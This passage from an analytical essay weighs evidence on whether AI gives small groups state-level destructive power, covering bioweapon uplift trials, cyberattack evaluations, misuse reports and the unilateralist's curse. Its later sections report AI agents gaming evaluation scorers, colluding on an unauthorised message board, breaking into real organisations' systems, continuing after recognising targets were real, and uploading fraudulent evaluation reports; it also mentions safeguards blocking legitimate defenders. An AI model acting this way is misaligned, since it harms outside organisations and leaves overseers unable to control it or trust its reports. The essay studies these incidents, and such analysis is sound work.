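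Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. Two attacks are too few to prove that, but Oklahoma City is still a useful baseline for the harm a small group can do without AI. A few men, with skills learned partly in the army, killed more than eight times as many people as Aum did with sarin.

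He is probably right about which attacks are more likely. But even an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing is far smaller than the attacks that once required a state, so his argument gives little support to binding rules on frontier AI development. He proposes that AI companies hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, work with the police to identify dangerous users, and make their models refuse more of the relevant requests.

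### What a short record can show

In February 2001, Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* described analysts who read this history in opposite ways. Some thought mass casualties were only a matter of time, while others saw no basis for concern. The anthrax letters that autumn did not settle the disagreement, because they killed people, but only five.

No small group carried out a catastrophic biological attack in the fifty years from 1970 to 2019, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of such an attack had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 60 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year it would have been about 95 per cent, so the record barely helps to distinguish between these two risks, even though one is ten times the other. The record does count heavily against a risk of 10 per cent a year, which would have left only about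 one chance in 200 of seeing no attack.

Rare attacks can also cause more deaths in the long run than common ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an earlier estimate that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. On that basis, attacks that kill 1,000 people are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person, but cause about 30 times as many deaths in total. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from smaller attacks. No terrorist has killed 1,000 people with a biological or chemical weapon, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, Aum's, reaches that number only if the injured are included.

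The better reply to the sceptics is that the obstacles may not last. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that estimates from historical data, including their own, leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons cheaper and easier to build. *Bioweapon.AI*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to Aum, arguing that each failure in its anthrax attack came from a gap in knowledge that more expertise could have filled.

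More knowledge would not have stopped Aum's leaders from exaggerating their progress or panicking about the police. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better even without AI. With AI, a group as badly organised as Aum might at least avoid many of the technical mistakes, if the AI can make up for missing practical experience. Researchers have since tried to measure whether it can.

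## What AI adds to a small group's abilities

AI gives a person uplift only if they can do something with it that they could not do as well with a search engine, a textbook or a video. An AI that correctly answers a question about a virus gives no uplift to someone who could have looked up the answer, and very little to someone who cannot act on it. Correct answers alone therefore do not show that frontier AI makes individuals or small groups much more dangerous. Researchers have four main kinds of evidence on uplift.

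| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, which compare a model's answers with experts' | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether a novice could get the knowledge out of the model and use it |
| Controlled trials, which compare people who have AI with similar people who don't | How much AI changes what people achieve | What people would achieve with newer models or more time |
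| Simulated exercises, in which people write plans or models attack artificial networks | Whether someone can get through a long series of steps | Whether the plan or attack would work in the real world |
| Reports of real misuse | What people try to do with AI | What they could have done without it, and what the company failed to notice |

In biology, the knowledge tests are much more alarming than the best controlled trial.

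### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

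Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculate that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The range is wide, but it makes a tenfold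 increase very unlikely.

Several other results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 per cent kept a cell culture healthy, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Still, some benefit seems more likely than none.

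If 1.4 times as many novices can make a virus with AI as without it, the number of people with the means (N) rises by at most 40 per cent. That is far less than the thousandfold increase that would make a catastrophe likely in a world where most people are harmless.

The trial is less reassuring about how hard the skills are to learn. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Danzig's team blamed Aum Shinrikyo's failure with bacteria partly on the lack of a "hands-on feel", yet some people can apparently acquire a related skill in a few weeks using only the internet. But the participants had a working, stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project. A terrorist would have to obtain everything in secret and then find a way to spread the result.

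Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer models, better software around them, or more practice in using AI could help more. A trial of the same design with late-2026 models would be more informative than another written test.

### Why models score higher than their users

Götting and colleagues' Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of difficult virology questions, and the leading models have outscored expert virologists on it. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their scores on this test. Models of the kind that outscore experts on the test therefore gave novices, at best, modest help in the laboratory.

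Novices do gain a lot when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on a range of biology tests. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds. In one coding exercise, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 with AI. But even with AI, novices got most of the answers wrong, and on a test that required long written answers about virology they did no better than those without it.

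Part of the gap between test results and laboratory results arises because experts write the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. This happened in Hong and colleagues' trial, where the models gave good step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive but often gave wrong answers for a task that involved assembling DNA. The people with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

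Physical skill explains some of the rest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The participants may not have used AI well. Four in ten, for example, never showed it a picture of their work. Those who used it more did no better at keeping cells alive, which counts against the idea that novices only need to use it more. Using it more skillfully might still help, but the trial can't show how much.

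If the main problem is that novices cannot judge the answers, trained people should gain more from AI. This has some support from exercises in which people write a plan for an attack and experts score it. In a 2024 exercise by OpenAI with 50 experts and 50 students, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, a think tank, found no significant benefit in a smaller exercise that year, but the models often refused to help. In a test of biologists with doctorates that Anthropic reported in 2026, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The improvement was substantial, but none of the plans was fully workable. Aum also had many plans, and these exercises do not test most of the problems that defeated it.

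### Attacks on computer networks

AI can do nearly all the work of attacking a computer network, whereas biology requires a person to do physical work in a laboratory. If a model can carry out a whole network attack, the person directing it needs little skill. Testing the model alone is therefore a much better way to measure how much it helps people with computer attacks than how much it helps them with biology.

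The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, the model's success rate at each step would have risen from about 96 to 98 per cent. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the improvement, since two equally good versions could differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

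Nobody defends the simulated network, so repeated attempts help an attacker much more than they would in reality. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten and can try five times without consequences has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, the first failure might alert someone who then cuts off access, which could keep the chance close to 30 per cent. Defenders may also notice an intruder halfway through an attack that would otherwise have worked. The test shows that a model can link many steps together, but not how often it would get past people who are trying to stop it.

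People have used AI to attack real networks, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes misuse of its model Claude that it detected between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic claims that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. According to the company, a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Associated Press's version of the claim, carried in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, is that even lone individuals can now create threats that would not have been possible a year earlier. Anthropic makes its claim about computer attacks and does not extend it to biological weapons.

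In one of its cases, people whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, they claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

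These cases are good evidence that a few people with AI can do a lot of damage quickly, but weaker evidence of how much AI added, because Anthropic could not watch the same criminals working without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and de Guzman's Love Bug reached millions of computers in 2000 without AI. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The most plausible benefit to criminals is speed. A criminal can use AI to make sense of an unfamiliar network in hours and then move on to the next, which before might have required several specialists.

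The damage was mostly stolen data and extortion, which is serious but far short of the harm that only a state could once cause. The argument for binding rules also requires evidence that a small group could use these abilities to cut off power or water for a long time, and neither the simulated attack nor Anthropic's cases provide it.

### Doing the work of a team

The need for accomplices is one of the stronger protections against catastrophic terrorism. Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons give some idea of how AI could weaken it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which seems to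 have failed, and asked Claude why within hours.

Volz infers in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the group belonged to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen. If so, it had far more support than a small actor would. A case from Russia is a better example of a small group using AI. Anthropic thinks that a small team of freelancers, with links to a university but not part of the state, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones meant to select and kill people without anyone's approval. The team loaded some of the code onto real hardware, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew.

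The people in these weapons projects already had expertise and equipment, and AI gave them extra labour more than new knowledge. Extra labour can still matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a million people with the skill for a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least five are willing in a given year is about 0.4 per cent, but the chance of at least three is 8 per cent. An AI that let three people do the work of five would therefore make it about twenty times as likely that enough willing people exist, even if it taught them nothing.

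This applies mostly to work on a computer. An AI can write software and check a design, but it cannot replace an accomplice who grows an organism or carries a weapon to its target. Software that runs laboratory equipment could change this, and Hong and colleagues mention it as a reason their results may not hold in future.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

The part of the report that drew the most attention describes five cases of biological research. Anthropic does not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, and does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

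| Research | Ties that Anthropic describes | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity | Civilian researchers, with work planned at a military research institute | Nothing on the original grant application, because a filter blocked it; later, some editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible institution, with no stated link to a government or army | Data analysis, study design and editing, by weaker models |
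| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, as a source of new medicines | A state-supported research programme | Help with building the catalogue and designing new molecules |
| Redesigned toxins | A national research programme | Design work and help with progress reports |

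None of these cases matches the picture of a lone malicious actor. The people involved were working scientists, several of them with state support. Anthropic describes a link to a state or an army in four of the cases, and the bird flu researcher apparently worked at an established institution. According to an NBC News summary quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected a link to a government or army, deliberate attempts by the researchers to hide their location and identity, or both. Neither that summary nor Anthropic's own account establishes government ties in all five cases. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are doing significant research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, but says they do not show that a biological threat from Claude's help is imminent.

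The cases therefore provide little evidence about small groups, but they do show how hard it is to keep determined users out. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries involved, so the researchers reached it through resellers and other intermediaries. In the chikungunya case, dozens of scientists used a platform whose developers used a competitor's more permissive model for the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. A private extremist with some money might be able to buy access from the same resellers. One reseller was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers when Anthropic found it.

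The virologist Wain-Hobson, who writes essays against risky virus research, mentions a BBC article in which Google described someone trying to get its model Gemini to produce a complete guide to making biological weapons. Such an attempt shows intent more clearly than any of Anthropic's five cases, but it doesn't show ability, and someone who asks so openly is probably not very skilled.

### Whether the research was dangerous

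Two former officials read Anthropic's report before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told the New York Times that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat detection, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons.

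Several scientists doubt that the research was dangerous or that AI made much difference to it. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen argued in the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Researchers often study mutations already found in nature, and may do so to learn how a virus causes disease or how to treat it. The poxvirus project aimed to weaken the virus, and the venom project to find painkillers and antidepressants. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, told Science that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. Anthropic withheld those details, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

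Wain-Hobson replies that the researchers hid who they were, which he thinks conscientious scientists would not do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic bans users from these countries whatever they are working on, so a scientist there who wants Claude's help with a harmless project has to hide too. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The fifth case is more suspicious because the researcher also asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which was not needed to get around the ban. Even that could have an innocent explanation, such as fear of a rival laboratory.

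The French virologist Marc Eloit, quoted by Wain-Hobson, said he had seen no case from Anthropic that would have been impossible without AI. He added that AI puts the protocols within reach of more people and could help someone discover new ways to make a virus more harmful. Anthropic likewise judged that the help in the bird flu case was limited and mostly clerical. In the poxvirus case, Claude saved a scientist a good deal of writing. Such help lets people who already have a laboratory, live viruses and a salary work faster. Nothing in the five cases shows that Claude gave anyone an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

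The scientists who object are probably right that Anthropic's cases don't reveal a weapons programme, but a real one could look much the same from outside. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can make the same request, a company has to decide whom to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making such judgements without democratic oversight.

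### How developers judge their own models

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons such as pandemic viruses. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but it applied the corresponding safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Ho and Berg ask whether AI labs' biorisk tests measure the risk of an actual weapon at all.

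Hong and colleagues' trial gives a partial answer for that generation, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 among other models. Novices got modest help at best, so the precaution seems to have come before any large danger. It was not necessarily a mistake, because the results arrived nine months after the release, and a company that waits for such a trial before adding safeguards will add them only after people have been using the model for months.

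Anthropic has since become more worried. It says that Opus 4 and other 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which the company defines as abilities the actor could not find anywhere else. Anthropic concluded that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

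The judgement about Opus 5.5 is worrying even though the model fell short of the higher threshold, because a known weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some existing diseases have killed millions. But reaching a threshold does not show that a person with the model could build a weapon. Developers infer this from tests and expert opinion, and the laboratory trial is a reminder that such inferences can go wrong. Developers could also underestimate the danger if testers fail to bring out everything a model can do.

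Anthropic has an interest in how people receive these findings. According to the Associated Press, it was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. If the company warns that a model is dangerous, investors also learn that the model is powerful, and governments may be persuaded to adopt rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A finding that its model had given a terrorist real help would instead expose it to lawsuits and bans. Anthropic therefore has reasons to exaggerate what its models could do in principle and to play down what they have done. This is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't show that the findings are false. Anthropic also loses some legitimate customers because of Fable 5's restrictions on biology, which it would have little reason to accept if it thought the danger was imaginary.

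### Novices, trained people and states

How much AI adds depends on what a person can already do. The direct evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 give novices in biology a modest benefit, and nobody has shown that a novice with AI could make and spread a deadly disease. The evidence of uplift is stronger for computer attacks, because the model can do much of the work itself. An individual who could not have broken into dozens of companies two years ago may well be able to now.

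In biology, trained people probably deserve the most attention. They can tell a good answer from a bad one, they may have access to a laboratory, and they did better with AI in the planning exercises. Hong and colleagues excluded them from their trial, so it did not measure how much they would gain in practice. If AI mainly helps people with some training, N will grow more slowly than if it helps everyone, because there are far fewer biologists than people with an internet connection, but each person added would be much closer to success. If the Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker came from this group.

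State-linked scientists are the clearest documented users of Claude for sensitive biology, but it adds the least to what they can do because states could already pay for experts and laboratories. AI may speed up their research and reduce the number of people who need to know about it. That is a reason to worry about secret state programmes or accidents in their laboratories, but it isn't evidence that small actors have become as dangerous as states.

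Many experts expect the gap to narrow. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026, and 70 per cent thought that AI either meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey measured opinion, and the 70 per cent figure does not separate those two views. The experts thought the main threat was that AI helps less skilled actors and states. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks that current chatbots have not fundamentally changed the threat, but that AI models specialised in biology might. In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported that it had used such a model to design a synthetic virus.

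The claim that AI makes small actors considerably more dangerous is therefore well supported for computer-based theft and extortion, and plausible but unproven for biological weapons. The case for adopting binding rules now has to rely on a forecast of what future models will be able to do, as well as on the record of what people have already done with AI. Relying on a forecast is reasonable when a single successful attack could kill millions and a treaty takes years to negotiate.

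## How one reckless developer can expose everyone

The evidence on uplift is about people who mean to do harm. But a reckless developer, even one acting in good faith, can put strangers at risk with one bad decision about a test or a release.

### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will get such a decision wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take a step that would greatly affect the others. They all care only about the common good, but they judge the step differently. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will be taken more often than is best, because only one person needs to overrate its benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the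 winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price. EA Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

Suppose that five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release. Each tests its own model and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is therefore

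1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

With ten developers it is about 65 per cent, even though each of them is exactly as careful as before.

This calculation assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on one evaluation that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a dangerous release would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which a shared test misleads everyone 5 per cent of the time and the developers otherwise make mistakes independently, so that each still has a 10 per cent chance of error overall.

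| Developers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | One shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |

When a shared evaluation fails, every developer may release a dangerous model at the same time. Developers could do better by testing separately and comparing their results before anyone acts. If the five developers in the example released their models only when at least three judged the models safe, a dangerous release would go ahead less than 1 per cent of the time.

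Requiring developers to agree can also block good ideas. Suppose the models are safe and useful, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking them dangerous. If all five had to agree, they would hold the models back 41 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their case for conformity. These are good reasons not to require a vote on every new product. They matter less for the few releases that could cause a catastrophe, because deaths, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed.

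*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* offers another reply, that the curse does not affect everyone who acts alone. A developer that knows it may be the most optimistic of several can allow for this by demanding stronger evidence before a release. But AI companies have reasons to be less careful than the people in the theory, who care only about the common good. A company that releases first may gain customers and investors, so it has a motive to believe reassuring test results.

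### Why open weights are a special case

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a mistaken release can do harm for much longer than it would with a closed model. Suppose access to a model creates a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. If the model is closed and the company withdraws it after a month, the total risk is 0.1 per cent. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, the risk over ten years is about 11 per cent. Conditions would probably change, though, because governments and companies could build defences against what the model can do.

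Publishing the weights also makes the model available to every malicious actor, including those whose accounts a company would have closed. One company's decision can therefore raise N, the number of people with the means to do harm, worldwide and overnight.

How much a release adds to the risk depends on what people can already download. A second open model with the same abilities makes little difference, so the most important decision is whether to publish the first model at a new level of ability. Open models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives everyone some time to find out what a new ability can do before anyone publishes a model that has it. But the unilateralist's curse still applies to that first release, because a single optimistic developer can make it alone.

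Defenders of open release say that it lets outside researchers study models closely, lets smaller companies and poorer countries build on them, and stops a few firms from controlling the technology. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a practical example of the benefits. When staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the July attack on the company's systems, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data on their own computers.

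This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders, although Hugging Face says it is not arguing against such safeguards. A company could avoid part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its closed model. The example also may not apply to biology, because a defender can repair software within hours of finding a flaw, but protecting a population against a new disease takes far longer.

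### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in separate environments. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason, judging by their written reasoning, was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

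No one had ordered the attack. The main model involved was an internal prototype, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

The agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials that its services use. The company had to rebuild part of its systems, but found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had broken into accounts on four publicly available services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

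Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If so, Hugging Face had discovered, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has conceded warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted a faster response. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI also said in a presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The company missed this problem for about two months, which is the strongest evidence of carelessness in the case.

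### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and Claude was online.

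In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, then used credentials from a security company to get further into that company's systems. In the third, it broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The oldest of the three models also recognised that its target was real, but continued.

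The earliest of the three incidents dates from April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It acted quickly once it checked, but up to three months had passed before anyone did. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what its developers intend. But in a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". So better-configured tests would have prevented these break-ins but would not have removed the behaviour behind them.

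Google and Meta have had similar accidents. According to Tom's Guide, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May, and a Meta model changed another company's internal systems. Anthropic, Google and Meta were all working with the same outside testing firm, Irregular, when their models went online by mistake, so the three companies' failures were not independent. Sharing an evaluator can stop one optimistic developer from deciding alone, but it can also spread one mistake to several developers.

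Government testers can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government e-mails and text messages.

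- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI reported it to an address that the government agency Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office heard about it.

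The agent opened non-public files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Services Australia had rated it low.

The delay in notification was more serious than the damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the weeks between discovery and notification to checking the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese found both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. The government was also slow, since nine days passed between OpenAI's message and the call to Albanese's office. If the agent had taken something criminals could use, they would have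 had almost three months to use it before the portal's owner knew of the weakness.

### How much harm the incidents did

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found some of this activity when checking its own systems. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that agents made test edits, which readers never saw, and sent millions of requests that may have contributed to an outage in May. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one model that paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and another that downloaded 147,451 rows of an organisation's non-public data.

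None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died or lost power or water, and OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The Love Bug did far more damage in 2000. But the incidents do show that a few firms' decisions can harm people and organisations that had no say in them. This supports part of the third step in the argument for binding rules, that a reckless developer can expose outsiders to harm. It does not show that the harm could reach a scale that once only a state could cause.

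After the first two companies disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta had not yet confirmed its own incident. Four large developers have now had such accidents, which makes a pattern more plausible, though the three that involved Irregular should count as weaker evidence than three separate failures would.

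The number of tests helps explain why careful companies can still have accidents. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. At that rate, a company doing 100,000 similar runs should expect about four break-ins. This estimate is rough, because four of the six break-ins in the review hit the same organisation. Still, a failure too rare to appear in a small trial can become likely across a whole testing programme. Even if there are few developers, each gives its models many chances to do damage.

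Whether these accidents point to something worse depends on why the damage was small. It may have been small because the agents had limited aims. At Hugging Face they were mostly trying to do well on a test, and a Hugging Face employee noted that they only simulated the destructive commands they tried. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. More worryingly, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something nobody had asked for, and more capable agents might have taken a more harmful shortcut if one had been available. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

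The way developers train models gives the worrying reading some support. Training rewards a model for scoring well, so if the scoring program doesn't detect cheating, training rewards the cheating too. According to Financiarul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that this may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, the same flaw could cause much more damage when agents control more important systems. But this is a hypothesis, and there is still a large gap between stealing test answers and causing mass deaths.

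### Whether the companies are correcting themselves

Companies have lost time and money responding to these incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said in August that a significant number of projects remained on hold until they met stricter security standards. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier forms of training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

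An opponent of binding rules could take this as evidence that the rules are unnecessary. The companies published embarrassing findings, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI also let outside investigators, whom it did not pay, read about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. No treaty required the companies to do any of this. Companies that fear lawsuits and lost customers may correct their mistakes faster than governments can negotiate rules.

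The repairs have not yet prevented further incidents. In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days, and had agents try to break out so that it could fix the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The exercise also helped outsiders by uncovering a flaw in a widely used data compression program, which OpenAI reported to its maintainers. Training resumed on 1 October. Five days later, a model that OpenAI was using to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about evaluation results, according to Financiarul. The later incidents seem to have been less serious than the July attack, so the repairs may be helping, but a few months is too short a time to tell.

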